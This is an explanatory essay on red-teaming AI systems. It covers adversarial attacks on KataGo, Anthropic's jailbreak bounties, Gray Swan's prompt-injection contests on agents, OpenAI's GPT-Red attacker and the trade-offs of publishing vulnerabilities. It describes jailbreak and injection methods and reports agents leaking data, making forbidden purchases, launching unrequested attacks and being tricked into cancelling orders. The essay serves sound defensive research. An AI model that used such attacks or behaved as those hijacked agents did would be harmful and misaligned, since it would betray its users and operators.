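The team's first attacker won by getting KataGo to stop playing too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are sure to be captured. KataGo passed without clearing them away, so the attacker passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

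Some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom, in which players agree on which stones are dead before they count. The researchers replied that they had switched off the features that make it do so. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where any move loses stones, and another attacker learned to set up those positions.

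Training from scratch against the version with the passing rule produced a more interesting attack. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save its stones with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might find. Instead it plays elsewhere, loses the ring and can't recover. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

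Against KataGo without search, this attacker won all 1,048 games. By the statistical rule of three, KataGo's chance of winning such a game is probably no more than 0.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 search steps per move. At that setting, the attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games. The attacker did slightly better against KataGo without the passing rule that the researchers had added, so it was not exploiting a fault introduced by that rule.

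Even when the Go program searched ten million steps per move, the attacker won 72% of its games. The test had only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 84%. Few people could use this much search as a defence, since a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware.

More search helps KataGo because it can detect traps that close within a few moves. As training went on, the attacker learned to set traps that closed later. In a sample of 25 wins against KataGo at a lower search setting, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins against KataGo at ten million steps, the average was 8.4. The researchers also returned to KataGo's last chance to win in each of five games it had lost and let it search a billion steps, and it chose a losing move every time.

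Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or the equivalent of running one data-centre graphics processor for six years. A version with about half as much training won 94% of games at 4,096 steps. The full training took about a million games, whereas KataGo had played about 57 million training games without learning to handle the trap. Millions of ordinary games may reveal less than a modest search for positions the program gets wrong, if players almost never create those positions.

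### Why self-play missed it

The attacker loses to beginners, even though it beats KataGo, which easily beats strong amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. When the team let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

The attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs whom KataGo would beat, which shows that it had found an exploit rather than learned to play better Go. If the team had trained a stronger Go program, it would have beaten the amateurs too. Ratings put players in a single order, so they can't represent a circle like this. The attacker's rank on KGS implied that it had practically no chance against KataGo.

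In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that in games like Go, circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, partly because self-play should have exposed any easy exploit and training should have removed it.

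Both players in self-play have the same blind spots. If the network treats a ring of stones as safe, the copy that owns the ring does not defend it and the opposing copy does not attack it. The game continues elsewhere, and the mistake does not affect the result. Self-play therefore tests a program well on the positions it tends to create but poorly on those a hostile stranger would create. DeepMind tried to cover some of that gap by training exploiter programs to find faults in AlphaStar.

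People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against the strongest bot on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The attacking program rarely beat Go programs other than KataGo. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Human players, however, used the same idea to beat both programs and others, including FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent whose code is not public. The players needed only some example games and a good understanding of Go, although discovering the exploit had taken millions of calls to KataGo's network.

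### DeepMind's test of its own program

A developer's own researchers can run this kind of search without the public. Timbers, Bard and colleagues did so at DeepMind in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), using copies of AlphaZero, an unreleased successor to AlphaGo.

The researchers wanted to measure exploitability, which is how badly a program does against its worst possible opponent. It equals the largest amount by which any opponent's average result against the program can exceed the result that perfect play guarantees. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, so nobody can calculate this exactly. Any attacker that researchers train gives a lower bound, because the program must be at least that exploitable.

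Like the team that attacked KataGo, Timbers and colleagues froze the program, trained an opponent against it and used the program's own network to predict its replies. They first tested the method on seven small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, and it found about 95% or more of the true value. In Go, they attacked two versions of AlphaZero that had learned to evaluate positions differently. One version won about 77% of the games between them, so a developer comparing them in the usual way would have chosen it. But the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one.

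Training the attacker first against an AlphaZero that barely searched, then gradually increasing that search, raised the attacker's success rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, however, read the published graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at its normal 800 search steps. They also estimate that this AlphaZero was between the level of a top-300 human player and slightly better than any human, so it was an easier target than KataGo with thousands of search steps. Even so, a closed team had found serious weaknesses in a private system without any outside players. Each experiment needed about 130 of Google's specialised chips.

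In both studies, access to the program and a deliberate search for exploits mattered more than the number of people involved. That favours closed testing, provided the developer actually looks for them and doesn't rely on a good record in ordinary games. Go suits automated search unusually well, because every game has a clear result and is easy to repeat.

The KataGo study also supports openness, though of a different kind from an open contest. The researchers were outsiders who could run the program as often as they liked without asking anyone. If KataGo had been private, its developer would have had to invite them or think of the same idea. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably worry less about worst cases if attackers have too little access to probe a system. The human victories over FineArt make that less reassuring, because people can learn an attack on an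 open program and use it against a closed one.

### Repair and renewed attack

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo. He chose positions from the attacker's games, spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, and had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from these positions. After several months, the original attacker rarely won. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched just 32 steps per move, and it won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) when that version used little or no search.

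KataGo's training against the attack looked like a successful repair until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. This took about half as much computing power as the attacker's original training. The attacker went back to winning, taking 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

The public had not exploited the weakness in years of ordinary use. Once Go players knew about the rings, however, they found variations that KataGo also misjudged, and Wu added those to its training.

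*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up by much the same team. They retrained the ring attacker against the December 2023 version of KataGo and found an unrelated weakness, which they exploited with a "gift" attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. In February 2024 Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Another retrained attacker then beat the May 2024 version with a larger, longer ring.

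| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

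The amount of search differs between rows, so they don't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse from one version to the next. The repairs did help. Each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computing power against the May 2023 version than against the unrepaired program, and when that version searched 100,000 steps, the attacker won only seven of 40 games. But each time Wu's changes dealt with the known attacks, the researchers were able to train a new one that worked.

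### Two stronger defences

Wu had to protect KataGo's ordinary play, so he could devote only a small part of its training to strange positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to sacrifice some playing strength. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

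Each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on. But after nine rounds, the final attacker still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 steps, having used about a quarter as much computing power. The team also trained a fresh attacker that had never met the eight intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of its games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave real protection against an attacker trained with little computing power, but not much against one that kept training.

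Tseng and colleagues used the other defence to test an explanation that Wu had proposed. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works outwards from small patches of the board. Wu thought that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 steps per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

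A Go program built without KataGo's convolutional design had the same weakness. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it when the program used 65,536 search steps per move. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo and which almost any amateur can beat, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps. The researchers conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining one. The self-play explanation is still a conjecture because they had not tested an equally strong program trained in some other way.

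A human player who has lost to one of these rings can recognise the next, even if it is longer or has a different group inside. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings in training but not the general idea, which would explain why it could defeat every old attacker and still lose to a new one.

Tseng and colleagues think that a fully robust Go program may still be possible. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. Finding that variety takes much more. In their nine rounds, training the attacker used 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while people attack it.

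A developer who repairs a weakness should let attackers study the repaired system before deciding that the repair has worked. Repeating the old attack is much easier, but it almost never beat a repaired version of KataGo that a retrained attacker could beat almost half the time.

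## Language models in public contests and closed tests

Language models are harder to score than a game of Go, where anyone can check who won. A model may refuse four forbidden questions out of ten, or answer all ten too vaguely to help anyone, and whoever runs the test has to decide how much of that counts as failure. This makes it hard to compare public probing with closed testing, because two tests that look alike may count different things as failure.

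### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

The closest to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which tested its new filters first on invited outsiders and then on anyone who wanted to attack them. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied for the bounty, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. It counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's headline figure for their effort is "over 3,000" hours, but its central estimate is 4,720, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

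Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained ten such answers, and nine contained more than six. No report had more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, and the best participant had six across all of their reports. Anthropic thinks the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading rather than the filters.

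The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in February 2025 that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The nine reports support him to some extent, because a system can leak a fair amount and still pass a test that it fails only if one jailbreak works on every question.

One report did seem to describe an attack that beat the whole system. Anthropic investigated and found that it had installed the filters incorrectly, so some text got through even after the filters flagged it. This is a clear case of outsiders finding a flaw that the developer didn't know about, although the developer had picked them.

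The public demonstration, held over a week in February 2025, had eight questions, all on chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants cleared all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had cleared every level but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later the company said that a participant had found one.

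The public's results after a week and the selected group's results after two months are not directly comparable, because the two groups attacked different systems. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would have been useless as a product. Anthropic later developed filters that refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than an unfiltered model, and the demonstration probably used something close to these. Filters that let more harmless questions through are likely to let more harmful ones through too, so the public probably had an easier target.

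The tasks and rewards also differed. Members of the public needed eight answers on one subject, while bounty testers needed ten answers on four subjects. The public learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, but for most of the bounty, testers got feedback on one submission and could then try once more. In the bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total. The public demonstration began without a prize, but on its third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

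The headcounts aren't comparable either. The demonstration's count of 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so it omits anyone who tried that question and gave up.

The hours were similar, so effort alone doesn't explain the different results. Chance could explain part of them. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there would be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720. The bounty's lack of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that its testers were worse. Chance is a less likely explanation for why nobody in the bounty got every answer. Four participants did so in the demonstration, and at that rate there would be only about a 4% chance of nobody doing so in 3,000 hours. The bounty's stricter filters and harder task could easily explain why nobody did.

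Anthropic hasn't published whether the winning jailbreak was new to its staff. People in the bounty had already tried most of the general kinds of technique that worked in the demonstration, so the public may have contributed a better combination rather than a new idea.

### What invited testers found later

Anthropic kept running bounties as it improved the filters, and in January 2026 it published results for four later systems. Testers again had eight questions. Anthropic called a jailbreak high-risk if it got acceptable answers to more than five of them, and the last column counts the jailbreaks that got acceptable answers to all eight.

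| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version meant for general use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The system in the top row has the same basic design as the one that survived the original bounty, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. Bounty testers found four universal jailbreaks in it and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. So invited testers can find universal jailbreaks when the system resembles one a company could sell. This suggests even more strongly that the original bounty and the public demonstration had different results because of the systems tested, more than because of who tested them.

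The table also shows how hard it is to tell whether a system has improved. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the final version. If that version had been no safer than the one in the top row, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

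Bounty testers also missed universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, which withstood 569,000 of their queries. Experts working outside the bounty found these jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Like the researchers who beat KataGo, they searched deliberately and found weaknesses that a much larger number of attempts had not revealed.

### Public contests on AI agents

Gray Swan's contests tested AI agents and drew far more attempts. In the one that AISI and several developers sponsored in March and April 2025, contestants worked through 44 invented situations. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and another sold medicines under a legal price limit. Contestants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by getting them to leak private information or make a forbidden purchase. They sometimes talked to the agent as its user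 and sometimes could only plant text in material it would read. Automated judges scored the entries, and human experts were available to hear appeals. Prizes totaled $171,800.

In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall rate, 12.7%, because it divides the successes by the number of user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they used planted text, compared with 5.7% when they talked to the agent directly.

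More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar abilities, but one resisted attacks much better than the other. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Anthropic's Claude models held up best, but every model in the contest eventually failed at every kind of task the organisers set.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most of the models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly every situation within 10 to 100 tries. So the contestants had found weaknesses common to many developers' models, and a company whose model nobody had attacked could still learn from the results.

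A smaller contest followed in late 2025, with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It was harder because an attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more capable of the 13 models tended to be slightly safer, but with so few models this could well be chance. How a developer trained its models seems to have mattered more than how capable they were.

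These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Contestants could read the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would often have to guess.

For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. A trick that worked on one task could count again on the next, so this growth does not show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The organisers identified a single template behind 63 successful attacks, all by one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models.

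*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes four other groups of near-identical attacks that worked widely, three of which also had a single author each. A few skilled people contributed much of what was useful, as in the market for ordinary software bugs.

The organisers reran a selection of winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, and at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten the toughest models were also the most likely to work on others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A public contest that includes only easily beaten models may therefore produce thousands of successful attacks that reveal little about the best-defended models.

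The organisers passed each company the attacks on its own models, but neither contest's published results show how many of them the company already knew about. Two of the three types of attack with the highest success rates in the later contest were forms of social engineering that researchers had been discussing for years. For these, the contest usefully confirmed that a known weakness remained.

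Gray Swan has since made this later contest a regular event. It held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. In November, Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a three-week public bounty on finished agent products, which Reflection calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

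### DEF CON and exercises for the general public

The first large public contest on language models was at DEF CON in 2023. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models people attacked there are several generations old. Singh and colleagues complain that such events cover only systems companies have already built. That complaint applies equally to the later contests, although some have included models the public couldn't yet buy.

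The three exercises that Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024 were meant instead to bring in people whom a developer would not normally consult, and to look for failures that matter in ordinary life. After an online round open to all US residents, two teams drawn from its top scorers met in October at a conference on machine learning and security. They tested products, mostly office software, that four companies had volunteered, and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing. In Singapore, the exercise on cultural bias produced data for new automated tests.

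*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* explains how the organisers designed these exercises and argues that other countries could copy them. It does not count the failures people found or compare them with what the developers already knew. The exercises show that members of the public will take part and that governments can use the results, but they do not yet show that the public finds more than a good closed team would.

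### What closed testers found first

The clearest discoveries from closed testing involved access or skills that would have been hard to provide in a public contest. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers working with GPT-4o before its release noticed it imitating a user's voice. AISI could see Astra launch simulated attacks that nobody had asked for only because OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters. The two researchers from METR and Redwood found holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring by attacking a system that customers never see.

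Specialists can find more when they persist, as they did in a test by CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI. CAISI found security flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. After further analysis, its staff found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. According to OpenAI, the combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

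Neither the original flaws nor the agent hijacking would have seemed important alone. A security tester might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a contestant on a web page could have hijacked the agent without finding them. CAISI had people who understood both and could spend time on a result that looked like a dead end. A contest that pays for the fastest or most numerous successes gives people little reason to pursue such results.

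None of this shows that the public would never have found the flaws in OpenAI's agent. Published examples also don't allow a fair comparison between public contests and closed tests, because developers decide which findings from closed tests to announce. A jailbreak that a company's staff found and fixed in private may never be published, while one found by the public may be on social media within minutes, even if the company already knew about it. A fair comparison would require the developer's own list of weaknesses from before the contest, and no such list has been available for the contests so far.

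### People against automated attackers

The most serious challenge to public contests is automated testing. Much of the case for using a crowd is that it makes many varied attempts. If a program can make millions of varied attempts in private, a developer could get most of the benefit without revealing its system's weaknesses to anyone.

As recently as 2024, OpenAI said that automated attackers lacked useful variety. By spring 2025, results were mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automation had the higher success rate on most and was particularly good at systematic search, while people sometimes did better when a challenge called for creativity. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites research in which the most capable model attackers matched experienced human testers. It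 also notes that people often miss strange-looking inputs that software can find when it has access to a model's internals.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario. A fixed list of older attacks succeeded in none of the same scenarios, so replaying old attacks was a poor test of a defence, as it was with KataGo.

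Nasr and colleagues still regarded people as the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, but their results don't clearly show that the crowd was needed. Against two of the defences, automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and contestants produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. We can't tell from these figures which method was better, because one is a success rate and the other is a count. But a developer would have learned from either method that its defence didn't work.

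*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. DeepMind's exploiter programs did a similar job for AlphaStar.

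When OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to study each one and adapt. Contest organisers hope to get roughly this kind of variety from a diverse crowd of participants, but here it came from diverse targets.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in its own copy of the late-2025 Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

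The gap between 84% and 13% is large, but it exaggerates the difference in skill. The contestants divided their time among 13 disguised models, and GPT-5.1 became available only partway through. GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models and could concentrate on one target. Its tools could also show it how likely the target was to produce particular words, which contestants couldn't see. GPT-5.5 with no special training did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. So a good part of GPT-Red's advantage came from its access to the target and its repeated attempts.

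People had also written the scenarios, which specified the agent GPT-Red should attack and the harm it should cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The case for public probing depends on this ability, which the comparison didn't test.

There is also some evidence that contest participants found one type of attack before GPT-Red did. Wallace and colleagues write that this type was "independently novel" when they discovered it, and that another group found it at around the same time. But it closely resembles a type that the organisers of the spring 2025 contest had already listed among the most common. In the late-2025 contest, the corresponding type had the highest success rate of the 27 that the organisers identified. GPT-Red's version may well be more sophisticated. Still, OpenAI had sponsored the spring contest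 and helped to design the later one, so it had good reason to know about this weakness before its automated attacker found it.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against the new model in the copied contest fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the original contest, apart from one that the grader had wrongly scored as a success. The human attacks are weak evidence of the model's resistance, since people had written them for older models and couldn't adjust them. The low success rate of GPT-Red is better evidence, because GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, see the result and revise the attack.

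But OpenAI had trained GPT-Red only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo's repair also seemed to hold until the researchers retrained their attacker against it. OpenAI expects to train stronger attackers on each new model, so it should be able to find out whether GPT-5.6 is similarly vulnerable. Until then, "below 4%" is best read as the success rate of an attacker trained only against earlier models.

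Human and automated testing are also becoming harder to tell apart. Some participants in Anthropic's original bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who later beat the company's two-stage filters relied on automated tools. Participants in public contests increasingly bring their own software, and they may give it goals that the developer never gave its own program.

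The public bounty of November 2026 would be a good place to test this because it covers finished products rather than isolated models in staged scenarios. A sponsor with its own automated attacker could run it on the same products before the bounty opened, seal the list of weaknesses it found, and later publish how many of the contestants' discoveries were not on the list.

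## Who gains when a weakness is published

Someone who beats an AI system's safeguards has to decide whom to tell. If she tells only the developer, it may repair the weakness or ignore her. If she posts her method online, the developer will probably respond, but anyone who wants to misuse the system can use the method. Many more people face this decision when the public can probe AI systems.

### Report, repair, publish

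Software companies and the people who look for flaws in their products have mostly settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the company. The company reproduces it, judges how serious it is, writes a patch (a code change that removes the flaw) and sends it to users. The finder publishes the details after an agreed time, usually 90 days from the report.

Delaying publication lets the company fix the flaw before attackers hear of it, and a deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. When the flaw is published, users learn why they need to update, and other programmers can check whether they have made the same mistake. But there is a risk even after the fix, since attackers can study the report, or the patch itself, and target people who haven't updated.

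This works well for software because patches often take only weeks to write, remove the flaw completely and cost little to distribute online. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) contrast software with door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. He said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

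AI researchers borrowed the same habits from software. In 2019 OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students who had built their own copy of the model argued that a delay of several months was excessive, because software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison with software without checking whether AI resembles it.

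### When publication prevents more harm than it causes

Publishing a weakness reduces harm if repairs and warnings prevent more damage than is done by attackers who would not otherwise have found it. Let *H* be the damage attackers would do with an unrepaired weakness, *r* the chance that they would find it without help, and *s* the chance that publication leads to a repair in time. A warning that lets people protect themselves counts as a repair here.

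Suppose attackers have a chance *r* of finding a weakness without publication, publication has a chance *s* of producing a repair that stops them, and a successful attack does damage *H*. Publication prevents damage when attackers would have found the weakness anyway and the repair works, which reduces expected damage by *r* · *s* · *H*. It causes damage when they would not have found it and the repair fails, which adds (1 − *r*) · (1 − *s*) · *H*. Publication therefore reduces expected damage overall when *r* + *s* is greater than 1. For example, if attackers have a 30% chance of finding the weakness themselves, the chance of a working repair must be above 70%.

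In an example with invented numbers, an unrepaired weakness in a shopping agent would let thieves steal $10 million. The table shows how expected losses change if the finder publishes the weakness at once instead of telling nobody.

| Chance that thieves find it anyway | 50% chance of repair | 90% chance of repair | 99% chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$4.5 million | +$0.5 million | −$0.4 million |
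| 30% | +$2.0 million | −$2.0 million | −$2.9 million |
| 80% | −$3.0 million | −$7.0 million | −$7.9 million |

Publishing a weakness helps when thieves would probably find it anyway, even if the chance of repair is only 50%, but when they are unlikely to find it themselves, even a 90% chance of repair isn't enough to make publishing helpful.

But the finder could also report the weakness privately, so silence is a poor baseline for judging publication. In the middle cell, thieves have a 30% chance of finding the weakness and publication has a 90% chance of getting it repaired. Expected losses are $3 million if she says nothing and $1 million if she publishes immediately. If a private report is just as likely to produce a repair, they fall to $300,000, because thieves succeed only if they find the weakness themselves and the repair fails.

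Immediate publication is better only if the company would act on a private report less than two-thirds of the time. In coordinated disclosure, the threat of later publication is meant to make the company act. A contract that forbids publication forever removes that threat, so the company needs another reason to make repairs.

The formula treats attackers as a single group that either finds the weakness or doesn't. Real attackers vary in skill, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. How many attackers fall in that zone depends on what the finder publishes. A paper that describes a general kind of weakness is mainly useful to capable people, whereas a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot is useful to nearly everyone who wants to misuse the chatbot. This is a good reason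 to announce a weakness and its severity but withhold the input that triggers it.

Researchers sometimes defend publishing by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard that argument. They suggest that a researcher instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse to publish.

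### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

The two best-known estimates of *r* come from ordinary software and appeared in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research institute RAND, studied a private collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers. After 90 days, other people had discovered 0.87% of them, according to CyberScoop. The figure was about 5.7% after a year and only 40% after 14 years.

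*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in records of flaws reported to the makers of four products. Of more than 2,600 serious flaws, 12.7% had been reported by two unconnected parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only two of 57 flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL had a duplicate. One of the two was the famous Heartbleed flaw, which two teams found within days of each other.

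An earlier version of the study put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher. Herr and colleagues had misread some labels in Chrome's records, where "duplicate" could mean that Google's testing software, or a single person, had reported the same flaw twice. Anyone who counts repeated discoveries in an AI contest can expect similar problems.

The studies differ partly because they measure different things. RAND studied flaws that their owners kept secret and measured how often they became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about hostile agencies that find the same flaw and also keep it secret. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if the finder reported it before the flaw became public, so they too missed anyone who found a flaw and used it secretly. But people hunting for rewards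 probably look for the same kinds of flaw, which would raise the rate of second discoveries.

With RAND's one-year figure, publishing beats silence only if the chance of repair exceeds about 94%. With the Android figure, the threshold falls to 78%, and for a flaw that would otherwise stay open for 14 years, it is 60%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how long the weakness would last. More than 60% of the duplicate reports on Chrome and Android came within a month of the first one. If attackers follow a similar pattern, a company that takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw leaves it open when they are most likely to find it, so the wait is less safe than the low rates of rediscovery suggest.

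Neither study covers language models, and the evidence on AI is mixed. People used KataGo for years without exploiting its trouble with rings of stones, which suggests that rediscovery is rare. But OpenAI's automated attacker and a separate research group found the same type of attack on language models at about the same time. Looking for jailbreaks also takes less technical training than looking for software flaws. Common tricks are probably rediscovered often and the most elaborate universal jailbreaks rarely, but this is a guess.

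### A lost game and a broken safeguard

When players worked out how to beat OpenAI Five and discussed it on Reddit, the worst result was that the system lost more games of Dota 2, so *H* was practically zero. Publishing everything immediately was clearly right, since it helped other players and gave OpenAI useful information. The experience with games is therefore good evidence about how people find weaknesses, but it provides almost no evidence about whether publishing them is safe.

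A jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon is at the other end of the scale. If the repair fails, publication could contribute to deaths that no later patch would undo. Shevlane and Dafoe note that higher stakes magnify the benefits of disclosure as well as its costs, so a large *H* doesn't by itself favour secrecy. But the finder is usually unsure about both *r* and *s*. Since publishing by mistake could be catastrophic and withholding by mistake means delay, it makes sense to report the jailbreak privately and withhold the method.

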